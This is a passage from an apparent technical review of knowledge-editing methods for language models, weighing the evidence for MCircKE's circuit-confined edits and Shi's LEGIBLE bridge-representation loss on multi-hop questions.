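Drawing a map from a single pair of prompts is riskier. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching scores in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's importance varied widely between inputs for the same task. With EAP and EAP-IG, small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits in both GPT-2 small and billion-parameter models. Their tasks were simpler than multi-hop questions, but the results suggest that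 replacing Messi with another footballer could change the map. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), teams improved their circuits by combining several sets of scores and by filtering out components with unstable contributions, but MCircKE does neither.

### From connections to trainable weights

MCircKE ranks the connections by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top K. Zhao and colleagues set K to 4,000 for GPT-2 Large (about 0.5% of its connections), 10,000 for GPT-2 XL and 5,000 for GPT-J. They add LoRA to each matrix in the circuit and freeze everything else. With a rank of 32 and a scaling setting of 8, the update is multiplied by 0.25. CaKE multiplies it by 4, so the same numbers in LoRA's thin matrices change the model far less in MCircKE.

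Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed K may suit some facts better than others. The circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) vary in size because each is the smallest found that achieves at least 80% of the whole model's performance. This threshold tests faithfulness, which Hanna and colleagues consider the main reason to trust a circuit. A circuit is faithful if the model behaves the same when every connection outside it is corrupted. They also found that building a circuit step by step gave more faithful results than taking the highest-scoring connections, as MCircKE does. Zhao and colleagues report no faithfulness test, so the connections in their circuits may not be enough to answer the question.

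The edit is also less confined than the map, because the scores select individual connections while LoRA changes whole matrices. If one connection from a head is on the map, training can change the head's output matrix, which affects every component that reads from the head. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many matrices a typical map makes trainable.

### What the maps of GPT-2 Large look like

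Zhao and colleagues mapped the circuits for 100 two-hop questions from MQuAKE in GPT-2 Large and added up the importance scores by layer. Three groups of layers stood out. In layers 0 to 10, the MLPs had most of the importance, which fits the idea that early layers look up the first fact. Another cluster of high-scoring MLPs appeared around layers 17 to 22, and in layers 29 to 35 both MLPs and attention heads scored highly. The middle cluster could be where the model looks up the second fact, but scores summed by layer can't show what the layers do.

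To separate reasoning from recall, Zhao and colleagues compared the maps for a two-hop question and a one-hop question. The two-hop question leads from the video game *Crysis 2* to its developer, Crytek, and then to English, while the one-hop question starts from Crytek. The components that were active only in the two-hop question were mostly in the middle and late layers. They conclude that an edit based on one-hop recall misses part of the computation. This agrees with the deeper look-up that Zhang and colleagues found when they developed IFMET, but it is a single example, and the two prompts also differ in length and wording.

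A third experiment measured the role of each attention head over 100 cases. The researchers ran the corrupted prompt, restored the output of one head from the clean run, and calculated how much of the original behaviour came back:

effect = (m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

m is the score of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. An effect of 1 means that this head alone restores the full preference for the clean answer. They calculated one effect for the bridge and another for the final answer, and labelled a head by whichever effect was more than twice the other.

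Of the 720 heads, 54 had an effect of at least 0.01 on either target. Among these, 14 mainly affected the bridge, 9 mainly affected the final answer and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the final-answer heads, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. A two-step computation would produce this order, although most of the heads don't clearly belong to either step.

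However, the bridge scores come from a different prompt. To measure a head's effect on the bridge, Zhao and colleagues asked only the first-hop question, such as which country Santos is a citizen of, where the answer is Portugal. The bridge heads therefore help the model give the first fact when asked for it, but the experiment doesn't show that they pass Portugal on to a second step when the model has to name the country's head of state.

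### How well the confined edits score

The table gives results on the corrected 3,000-case sample of MQuAKE-CF, in percent. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of MCircKE that trains on CaKE's practice questions. They mix up some rows and columns when discussing GPT-2 XL, so the figures here come from their tables.

| Model | Method | All cases | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
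| GPT-2 Large | LoRA | 24.1 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 48.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | CaKE | 35.0 | 37.0 | 29.4 | 40.4 | 71.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | MCircKE | 50.4 | 67.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | MCircKE with CaKE's data | 47.3 | 54.1 | 39.1 | 49.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA | 25.6 | 42.0 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | CaKE | 40.5 | 46.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | MCircKE | 49.0 | 64.8 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 73.9 |
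| GPT-2 XL | MCircKE with CaKE's data | 49.4 | 58.1 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-J | LoRA | 9.8 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-J | CaKE | 56.3 | 61.8 | 46.8 | 62.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-J | MCircKE | 59.3 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 31.2 | – | – | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CaKE | 35.4 | – | – | – | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MCircKE | 46.2 | – | – | – | 87.9 |

MCircKE leads CaKE on every model, by 15 points on GPT-2 Large, 8 on GPT-2 XL, 3 on GPT-J and 11 on Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 Large, most of the gain comes from two-hop questions. On four-hop questions, the two methods are only a point apart.

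The Qwen2.5 comparison is doubtful because Zhao and colleagues' scores for the competing methods differ so much from those of Yao and colleagues, who developed CaKE. On the same sample, Yao and colleagues report 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME, while Zhao and colleagues report 35.4% and 39.0%. Yao and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model and Zhao and colleagues may have used the base model, but it would be surprising if that alone raised CaKE's score so much and lowered ROME's. MCircKE's 46.2% is well below the 63.1% that Yao and colleagues report for CaKE.

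The other baselines also seem suspiciously weak. Plain LoRA recalls only 48% to 53% of single facts in the older models, although fine-tuning on one short statement should store it easily. ROME recalls 52.5% in GPT-J, but Zhong and colleagues measured 88.3% with a similar test. As in CaKE's comparison with LoRA, weak recall in the baselines makes the new method's advantage look larger.

Repeating the new object could also explain much of MCircKE's score. About four in five two-hop cases in Shi's test set have that object as their answer. A model that matched plain LoRA's accuracy on these cases and failed all the others would score between 65% and 71%. MCircKE scores between 65% and 68% on two-hop questions in all three older models. The models and training texts differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a model could reach these scores without reasoning with an edited bridge.

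The results on MQuAKE-T suggest the same thing. GPT-2 Large edited with MCircKE answers 98.9% of multi-hop cases correctly, compared with 40.3% for CaKE and 19.4% for LoRA. A model this small (774 million parameters) is much more likely to be repeating the new office-holder's name than combining facts almost perfectly.

Adding CaKE's practice questions lowers GPT-2 Large's two-hop score from 67.9% to 54.1%, even though the model recalls more single facts. CaKE's page task may be responsible, since it trains the model to answer with a page number and so weakens its tendency to repeat the object. However, the same data raises the four-hop score from 41.5% to 49.3%.

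Zhao and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for first-hop and last-hop edits. Their closest evidence comes from the hidden states after first-hop edits, where they used the logit lens to rank the new bridge among all the tokens the model could produce. At the final layer, its median rank improved from 1,072 before the edit to 34 afterwards. The edit clearly brings the new country closer to being an output. But, as with the logits in the CaKE paper, a model that had merely become more likely to output "United Kingdom" would show the same improvement.

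### Do the controls show that the map matters?

Zhao and colleagues compared MCircKE with three other choices of which weights to train in GPT-2 Large. They used 1,000 MQuAKE cases. These were apparently all two-hop, since the scores for MCircKE and for training the whole model almost match the two-hop scores in the main results.

| What training can change | Single facts | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
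| The whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLP layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Randomly chosen connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| The mapped circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |

The clearest comparison is between editing the whole model and editing only the MLP layers, because the two versions recall nearly the same share of single facts. Letting the attention weights change as well raises multi-hop accuracy by 13 points. This counts against Yang and colleagues' decision to leave attention unchanged in ACE, but the gain doesn't depend on a circuit map, since neither version uses one.

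MCircKE's lead over training the whole model is harder to interpret, because training the whole model could, in principle, make every change that MCircKE makes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that freezing the other weights stops training from disturbing the reasoning. That is plausible, but the training settings may also suit the smaller set of weights better. Shi's plain LoRA scores 67% to 71% on two-hop cases in larger models, so ordinary fine-tuning can do better than it does here.

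The random control matters most because it is the only one that keeps the number of connections fixed while ignoring the scores. With random connections, the model recalls only 26.4% of the edits directly, so it usually has no new fact to reason with. Its low result, 15.1% against 67.7%, is therefore weak evidence about whether a fact learned outside the mapped circuit would be usable.

It is also unclear why the random version failed. If Zhao and colleagues drew 4,000 of the roughly 811,000 connections with equal probability, the draw would touch nearly every MLP layer and about three quarters of the attention matrices. With LoRA on all of these, the model should learn almost as well as when every matrix is trainable, yet it recalls less than half as many facts. Either the procedure trains something narrower than its description implies, or the training went wrong. A fairer control would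 match the number of trainable weights in each layer and train until the model had learned the fact.

Varying the size of the circuit gives somewhat better support for the scores. With only 100 to 300 mapped connections, GPT-2 Large still recalls about 62% of single facts, far more than with thousands of random ones. Four-hop accuracy falls to about 25%, and performance levels off above 2,000 connections. Zhao and colleagues infer that direct recall needs a small set of components while reasoning needs a larger network to route the fact. However, plain LoRA, which uses no map, achieves only 16.9% on four-hop questions. If the small circuits left out essential routes, they should do worse than plain LoRA.

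### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

There is a more general reason to doubt that a good map leads to a good edit. ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, a form of patching. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer recalls the fact, then restores hidden states from the normal run, a few layers at a time, to find which ones bring the fact back. If the layers with the strongest effect are where the model stores the fact, they should also be the best ones to edit.

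In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing shows which layer to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured each fact's tracing effect at several layers and edited the fact with ROME at each of them. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of where tracing seemed to locate the fact.

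ROME achieved, on average, at least 96% of the possible increase in the new object's probability at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They also tried tasks that more closely resemble tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already had. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than about 3% of additional variation. They conclude that tracing shows where a fact passes through the network during a run, but not where best to edit it.

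MCircKE differs from those experiments in ways that could matter. It scores connections and includes attention heads, while Hase and colleagues traced and edited MLP layers. They also tested direct recall, which an edit can achieve from almost any layer. Multi-hop questions are harder because a new fact can arrive too late or in the wrong place for the second step. Accuracy differs between first-hop and last-hop edits, which shows that location matters for these questions. Location could therefore matter for using a fact even if it doesn't matter for storing it.

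Even so, the controls don't address the central finding of Hase and colleagues. Their result is evidence against the idea that a map of one fact shows the best place to edit that fact, though some parts of the model could still be better to edit than others. Comparison with a random set of connections can't test this idea, because the random set may do badly just by missing components that are useful for every edit. The right control would swap the maps, for example by editing Fernando Santos's citizenship through the circuit found for *Crysis 2*. If the edit worked just as well, one general set of components would be enough for all facts. This is a real possibility, because Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different facts overlap more than random ones.

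*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading a random control can be. Earlier work had found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to control whether a model answers truthfully. When Wang and Veitch added a fixed direction to the output of those heads, the model became more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference looked like strong evidence that the 16 heads had a special role in truthfulness.

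Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed direction with one optimized through a form of LoRA restricted to the chosen heads. With this better edit, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning all the heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads they tried individually, five were each enough on their own. Random heads had failed in the first control because the edit was poor. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in one 7-billion-parameter model, so their result may not carry over to facts. But MCircKE's random control, with a recall of 26.4%, also looks like a poor edit.

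### The map is drawn from the test question

Zhao and colleagues map the circuit using a multi-hop prompt built from the original facts supplied with each MQuAKE case, which are also the facts behind the test question. In the Santos example, the mapping prompt asks for the head of state of his country of citizenship. If the edit changes his citizenship, the test question asks for the same thing. The prompt and the question use the same two relations in the same order, and may differ only in wording. The test answer doesn't leak into the weights, because the correct answer is different after the edit and MCircKE doesn't train on the question, but the choice of which weights to train still depends on the test question.

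In practice, someone who changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship can't know whether a later user will ask for his country's capital, currency or official language. MCircKE would need to map the circuit for one of these questions, several of them, or a generic one, and Zhao and colleagues test none of these options. CaKE and plain LoRA don't use the second relation at all, so the comparison with them is uneven. ACE has a milder form of the same problem, since Yang and colleagues ranked its layers using all the questions in their dataset.

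How much this matters depends on which part of the map the edit needs. A first-hop edit needs only the new country and its route to the last token to be right. If that route is the same for every second relation, a map drawn from the head-of-state question should also help with the capital. If it varies by relation, the edit might work for the mapped question but leave the other answers based on the old country.

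MCircKE's training does not require the new country to reach the second look-up. The map determines which matrices can change, but the loss rewards the model only for completing a plain statement of the fact with the new object. So a component on the map can stay the same, or change in a way that only makes "United Kingdom" a more likely output.

A direct test would map the circuit using one second relation and then ask questions that use others. RippleEdits would suit this test well because it has several questions about each edit's consequences. The same experiment could include a map from the one-hop prompt, which doesn't require knowing the later question. If all the maps gave similar accuracy on first-hop-edit questions, MCircKE could be useful for unseen queries, but the detailed circuit would not be the reason. If only the map with the matching relation worked, the published scores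 would overstate how well MCircKE's edits generalize to other relations.

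## Does it help to train the representation that the second hop reads?

MCircKE, CaKE and plain LoRA all train on the words a model outputs and don't directly constrain its hidden states. Shi argues that this is why their edits so often fail to carry through to a second hop. Fine-tuning on "Eddie Mathews is a citizen of the United Kingdom" teaches the model to output "the United Kingdom" at the end of that sentence. But the model can name the country's capital only if its hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase, "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of", resembles the one it has when the text names the United Kingdom directly. Otherwise the later layers have no new country to look up. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a loss that trains this hidden state directly.

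The models handle each hop well enough separately. After an edit, Shi's models recall the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and the unedited models know 86% to 91% of the second-hop facts. Yet with plain LoRA they correctly answer only about 30% of questions whose first hop was edited, so the new country does not seem to reach the second hop.

Lin and colleagues had already found a mismatch of this kind in small models, between the bridge as an output of the first hop and as an input to the second, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* proposes the same cause for failures in large ones. Shi goes further by measuring the mismatch in edited models and removing it through training. Shi's paper is a single-author preprint, and there seems to be no published reply or replication so far, so most of the evidence for LEGIBLE comes from its designer.

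### Where the second hop reads the bridge

According to Shi, the second hop "reads" the bridge when attention heads at later positions copy information from the end of the bridge phrase. Shi first experimented on unedited models to find the layers where this happens.

If the question asks for the capital of Eddie Mathews's country, for example, Shi runs the model on the neutral sentence "This is about the United States" and saves the hidden state at the end of the country's name. This state replaces the one at the end of the bridge phrase, at the same layer. If the second hop hasn't yet read the country from that position, accuracy should rise. The table compares the best accuracy from this replacement with the accuracy when the prompt names the bridge entity directly.

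| Model | No replacement | Best single layer | Bridge named in the prompt | Layers where replacement works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2 to 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0 to 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6 to 12 |

Accuracy is low even when the prompt names the entity, because Shi kept chains whose second fact the model hasn't learned and scored only one wording. Replacement reaches 60% to 90% of the accuracy obtained by naming the entity. The upper end of each range of layers indicates roughly where the second hop starts reading the bridge, because a state inserted at layer 2 stays in the residual stream and is still available at layer 10, but one inserted above layer 10 or 12 increasingly comes too late.

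To find the layer at which later positions stop reading the bridge phrase, Shi took about 250 chains per model that the unedited model answered correctly. Shi then blocked all later positions from attending to the end of the bridge phrase from a chosen layer upwards. Qwen2.5 kept 86% of its correct answers when the block began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24. Llama-3 kept 84% from layer 16 and 95% from layer 18, and Qwen3 kept 81% from layer 24 and 93% from layer 26. Some of Qwen2.5's answers therefore depend on information that it takes from the bridge phrase at layer 22 or above, which is very late in a 28-layer model.

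The same experiment shows that this position isn't the only source of answers. When the block began in the early layers, the models lost only 40% to 48% of their correct answers. For the rest, they may have used a shortcut from the subject to the answer, worked out the bridge at another position, or read the bridge in layers below the block. Shi's reading window therefore describes one important route through the network but doesn't fully explain how models answer two-hop questions.

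### What fine-tuning leaves at the bridge

The next step was to check what edited models have at that position. Shi measured how far the hidden state h at the end of the bridge phrase is from e, the unedited model's state when it reads the new entity's name:

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

A distance of 0 means the two states are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance over 154 first-hop-edit questions was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain LoRA and 0.82 after CaKE. Both kinds of training taught the model the new fact but left the bridge slightly further from the new entity than before. After LEGIBLE, the median was 0.16.

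Another comparison shows that fine-tuning does weaken the old entity somewhat. Before the edit, the bridge at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions. After plain LoRA or CaKE, the share was 37% or 38%. But the bridge is still closer to the old entity in more than 60% of questions, and the models' mistakes are often consistent with this. For example, after an edit that makes Portugal the country where gelato was created, the models trained with plain LoRA and CaKE both give "Rome" as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

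An old bridge explains the answer "Rome" more easily than it explains the other common mistake, where the model repeats the edit's new object. In one of Shi's examples, the edit replaces John le Carré with Norman Lear. After editing with two of the competing methods, the model answers the two-hop question with "Norman Lear", although its state at the bridge is still closer to the one for le Carré. The new name must have reached the output some other way, most likely because training raised the probability of outputting it.

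To test whether the wrong bridge causes the wrong answers, which these measurements don't show, Shi took the edited models and replaced only the hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase with the unedited model's state for the new entity. On the fill-in-the-blank version of 213 first-hop-edit questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54–55%. When Shi inserted the state for the old entity or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was at most 20%. When Shi put the old entity's state back into models trained with LEGIBLE, accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%.

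| Model | Unedited, original facts | Edited by other methods, new bridge inserted | Unedited, new bridge inserted | Edited with LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 54–55% | 68% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 35–45% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 45–51% | 58% | 58% |

The most convincing evidence for Shi's argument is that the fine-tuned model can still find Lisbon if its hidden state represents Portugal in the right place. Training therefore hasn't destroyed the second fact or the model's ability to look it up.

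The table doesn't quite support Shi's further conclusion that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong. The same insertion works 7 to 22 points better in an unedited model than in an edited one, so fine-tuning must also do some harm elsewhere. One possibility is the edited model's tendency to repeat the new object, which a correct bridge wouldn't remove.

### How LEGIBLE trains the bridge

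LEGIBLE trains on the same sentences as Shi's plain LoRA and adds two terms to the loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss. Shi sets the weight w to 3. The first new term trains the bridge:

L_read = ‖hₜ(d(s)) − eₜ(o)‖² / ‖eₜ(o)‖²

Here d(s) is a short description of the bridge, such as "the country of origin of gelato", and hₜ(d(s)) is the edited model's hidden state in layer t at the end of that description. The target eₜ(o) is the unedited model's hidden state in layer t at the new object in "This is about Portugal". The loss is the distance Shi used to measure the bridge, averaged over several descriptions.

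The other term keeps the model from treating everything as Portuguese:

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖hₜ(d(s′)) − h⁰ₜ(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰ₜ(d(s′))‖²

Each s′ is another subject of the same relation, and h⁰ is the unedited model's state. This term matters mainly for other facts. In an early version of the method, leaving it out lowered two-hop accuracy from 68% to 63% on Qwen2.5 and raised it from 48% to 52% on Llama-3, both on small sets of questions. L_read must therefore produce nearly all of the improvement on two-hop questions.

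For the gelato edit on Qwen2.5, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model names the role that the answer plays for the subject, for example "country of origin". Two such nouns give four descriptions, including "the country of origin of gelato" and "gelato's country of origin".
2. The unedited model reads "This is about Portugal". Its hidden state at the end of "Portugal" in layer 24 becomes the target.
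3. The unedited model also reads descriptions of three other subjects' countries of origin. Those states become the targets for L_keep.
4. LoRA training makes "Portugal" the likely completion of the edit sentence and moves the state at the end of each gelato description towards the target.

Shi then asks for the capital of the country where gelato originated, and the model answers "Lisbon". The training text contains no question about capitals. The bridge phrase, "the country where gelato originated", doesn't match the descriptions either, since those are all noun phrases. In Qwen2.5, the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in every test question, including the three quarters whose bridge phrase never appeared in training.

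The descriptions have to end in a word that refers only to the bridge entity. Shi's early versions included phrases such as "the continent where s is located", which trained the model's representation of "located" to resemble that of the new entity. On some longer questions, the model then gave "located" as its answer. Switching to noun phrases raised accuracy on those questions from 69% to 92%.

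The layer t is the lowest one from which the model can lose all attention to the bridge and still keep at least 90% of its correct answers. Reading ends at this layer, which is 24 for Qwen2.5, 18 for Llama-3 and 26 for Qwen3. Training Qwen2.5 at layer 24 gave an accuracy of 62% to 71%, compared with 57% to 59% when Shi trained it at layer 10, where reading starts. After training at layer 10, the state drifted back towards its old value, reaching a distance of 0.56 by layer 24. A loss at a high layer also changes the layers below it, because they help to produce the state. In Qwen2.5, the bridge starts to move at layer 8.

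L_read helps little when the edited fact comes last. If an edit moves the capital of Spain to Hartford, LEGIBLE trains the representation of "the capital of Spain" to resemble that of Hartford. A question about the capital of Picasso's country doesn't contain that phrase, and its answer is Hartford, which plain LoRA already tends to output. The model would still need to retrieve the new fact from an inferred Spain. Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model failed at this step on facts that had never appeared in its two-hop training questions.

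### Earlier attempts to train hidden states

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, describes two earlier training losses on the bridge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented chains of facts, such as that Russ's wife is Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The training data included the single facts for every chain and the two-hop questions for 450 of them. The two-hop questions for the other 243 chains served as the test.

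The extra loss applied at layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the bridge's description. If h is the hidden state there and o the bridge, the two versions are:

logit-lens loss = cross-entropy between o and W_U · RMSNorm(h)

embed-lens loss = −cos(W_E o, h)

W_U is the model's final output matrix, and RMSNorm is the normalization step before it, so the logit-lens loss trains h to predict the bridge's name as if it were the next word. W_E o is the input embedding of that name, so the embed-lens loss trains h to point in the same direction as W_E o.

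Neither loss helped, and accuracy on the test questions stayed at chance. The extra loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The model had apparently memorized the bridge for each training question instead of learning to find bridges in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a correct bridge would have helped, because the model never formed one on the test questions.

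Balesni and colleagues also note that their losses train the model to represent the bridge but not to use it for another look-up. They suggest rewarding the bridge's influence on the final answer, but this would need second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training runs on many machines. They also tried to put the facts in the right order by training first hops only in layers 0 to 12 and second hops only in layers 12 to 24. Accuracy again stayed at chance, so having two new facts in the right order isn't enough to connect them.

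Their results were better when only the first fact was new, as it is in a first-hop edit. In those tests, which include the question about Kevin's favourite programming language, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly, although it could recall about 65% of the second facts. Some newer and larger models do better on facts from pretraining. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* reports 60% for Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions without written reasoning. That result doesn't show how well such a model would connect a newly learned fact to another.

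Shi gave both losses a fairer test by applying them to the bridge of the edited fact itself, at the same position, layer and weight as LEGIBLE. On first-hop-edit questions, the embed-lens loss scored 15% to 26% across three models and the logit-lens loss 26% to 30%, compared with 30% for plain LoRA. Changing the weight didn't help, as both losses scored 28% to 34% on other questions with Qwen2.5 at weights from 0.01 to 10.

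LRSD (layer-wise representation self-distillation) trains the subject instead of the bridge. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models about 1,000 facts at a time from biomedical and academic databases. For example, they taught that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Six models recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions.

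To find out why, Dai and colleagues copied the subject's hidden state from one layer to another within the same question, much as Biran and colleagues did with back-patching. With the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy on the biomedical facts rose from 12% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 18% to 46% in Llama-3.1-8B. Copying worked best from early or late layers into middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that training stores new facts in layers that the model doesn't use for reasoning.

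As a control, they inserted the state of an unrelated subject, and Qwen2.5-7B reached only 19%. But the control inserts each state only into the layer it came from, which allows 28 attempts in this model. The main test uses the real states and tries every pair of layers, for 784 attempts. Some of the difference could come from the extra attempts.

LRSD turns the finding into a loss on the subject's tokens:

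L_LRSD = average over the subject's tokens of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

h_mid comes from the layer halfway up the network and h_late from the layer three quarters of the way up. Training treats h_late as fixed, so only the layers up to the middle one change to reduce this loss. The total is the usual cross-entropy plus λ times L_LRSD.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | LRSD, λ = 0.1 | LRSD, λ = 1 |
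|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 11.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |

At both weights, LRSD did better than plain fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons that used the same random seed. The models still get more than four fifths of the questions wrong, though, and Dai and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. The reason for the gain is less certain than the gain itself. The same loss had no effect when applied to the tokens just before the subject, so the position matters. But when the researchers trained layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B to resemble layer 11, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 15.9%. This fits their finding that early states can help too, but it means the gain doesn't depend on bringing information down from the late layers.

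In Shi's comparison, LRSD scored 11% to 25% on first-hop-edit questions, worse than plain LoRA on every model. Shi's explanation is that LRSD makes the subject's middle layers resemble its own late layers, which does not make the bridge phrase resemble the new entity. This is plausible, but the test put LRSD at a disadvantage. Dai and colleagues had chosen the published settings while training small models on 1,000 facts at once, and Shi applied them to larger models with one edit at a time. Shi tried several weights for the two lens losses but reports no such search for LRSD.

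### Does the choice of target explain the gain?

LEGIBLE adds descriptions, neighbouring subjects and a loss on a particular layer to plain LoRA. To isolate the effect of the target state, Shi trained the bridge to match six different states and kept everything else the same. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on first-hop-edit questions across Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Qwen3.

| What training makes the bridge resemble | Accuracy |
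|---|---|
| The model's state when it reads the new entity's name (LEGIBLE) | 62–71% |
| Its state just before it copies the new entity's name | 49–67% |
| Its state at the bridge with the new fact in the prompt | 25–32% |
| The vector with which the name enters the network | 25–27% |
| The vector that makes the model output the name | 22–23% |
| Its state when it reads an unrelated entity's name | 15–23% |

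The descriptions and the extra loss don't help unless the target is right. The unrelated entity shows this best, because its target is an ordinary hidden state that differs from LEGIBLE's only in the entity it represents.

Shi's distinction between reading and saying is harder to establish. Shi took the copying target from a prompt that gives the entity's name and then asks for it again. The resulting state makes the model output the name at least 99% of the time, yet training the bridge to resemble it works fairly well. Shi replies that this state also contains the model's reading of the entity, whereas the output vector doesn't. But even after Shi rescales them, the input and output vectors are unlike anything the model normally has at layer 24, and they may fail because later layers can't use such unfamiliar states. Under either explanation, the target should be a state the model itself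 produces for the entity.

The distinction is also less sharp in another of Shi's experiments, where Qwen3-4B learned an invented relation, "holiday destination". LEGIBLE raised accuracy on questions about the destination's language from 47% to 82%. The embedding and logit-lens targets helped too, but much less, raising it to 60% and 57%.

Varying the weight w gives a more gradual test. The figures below are for Qwen2.5, where w = 0 is plain LoRA.

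| Weight w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the new entity | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy on first-hop-edit questions | 30% | 51% | 63% | 66% | 71% | 69% |

Accuracy rises as the bridge gets closer to the new entity and stops rising when the bridge stops getting closer, as one would expect if the bridge causes the improvement. A very small weight is enough for a large part of the gain, so the bridge doesn't have to match the target exactly. The new terms also work alongside other training data. Adding them to CaKE raised its accuracy on these questions from 27% to 64% on Qwen2.5, with the practice questions unchanged.

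Shi also looked for the same relationship across editing methods by correlating accuracy with the share of layers in the reading window where the bridge is closer to the new entity than to the old one. The correlation was 0.95 across 18 edited versions of Qwen2.5, 0.84 across 14 versions of Llama-3, and 0.89 across 14 versions of Qwen3.

These coefficients are weaker evidence than they appear. Many of the points are variants of LEGIBLE with a different weight or target, so they aren't independent methods. Most of the others are close together, with the bridge resembling the new entity in about half of the layers and accuracy between 18% and 36%. A tight group at the bottom and a few versions of LEGIBLE at the top would produce a high correlation almost regardless of where the points in between fall.

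AlphaEdit is the most informative point because it lies in between and has no loss term for the bridge. In Qwen2.5, its bridge resembles the new entity in 68% of the layers, and it answers 53% of the questions. LEGIBLE with a weight of 0.1 has almost the same values, 67% and 51%, so two very different ways of editing lead to similar accuracy when they leave a similar bridge. Inserting a state or training towards it shows that the bridge can change the answer, but Shi chose those states. The correlation adds AlphaEdit's result, which suggests that the bridge also accounts for differences in accuracy when a method was not designed to change it.

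The pattern also holds within single methods. Models trained with plain LoRA, CaKE or the logit-lens loss correctly answer 36% to 45% of the questions where the bridge resembles the new entity in most of the window, and 14% to 24% of the rest. This difference could have another cause, since a model may both represent a famous country more clearly in the bridge and know more of the facts that the second hop needs. Closeness to the new entity also can't be the whole explanation, because these models fail more than half the time even when the bridge resembles it in most of the window.

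Models can also have poor bridges without fine-tuning. When Shi inserted the right state into the unedited Qwen2.5, the model answered 68% of the fill-in-the-blank questions correctly, compared with 51% from its own facts. Rewriting the model's original facts with LEGIBLE, which adds no new information, raised accuracy on the original chains from 54% to 67%, while plain LoRA on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. These results bear on Yao and colleagues' proposal that a weak bridge causes some ordinary failures. Unlike back-patching, Shi's replacement stays at the same layer, so the improvement must come from the better bridge.

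Shi believes that pretrained facts, like edited ones, are often stored as answers for the model to output. As evidence, Shi tested 1,302 facts about who wrote a given work. At the end of "was written by", the logit lens ranks the author among the top ten words 78% of the time. At the bridge position in "The person who wrote … died in", the author ranks that high at most 0.1% of the time. But the logit lens shows what the model is about to output, and the next word there is "died", so a low rank is expected. Biran and colleagues often found the bridge at this position using Patchscopes, a test that doesn't depend on the next word.

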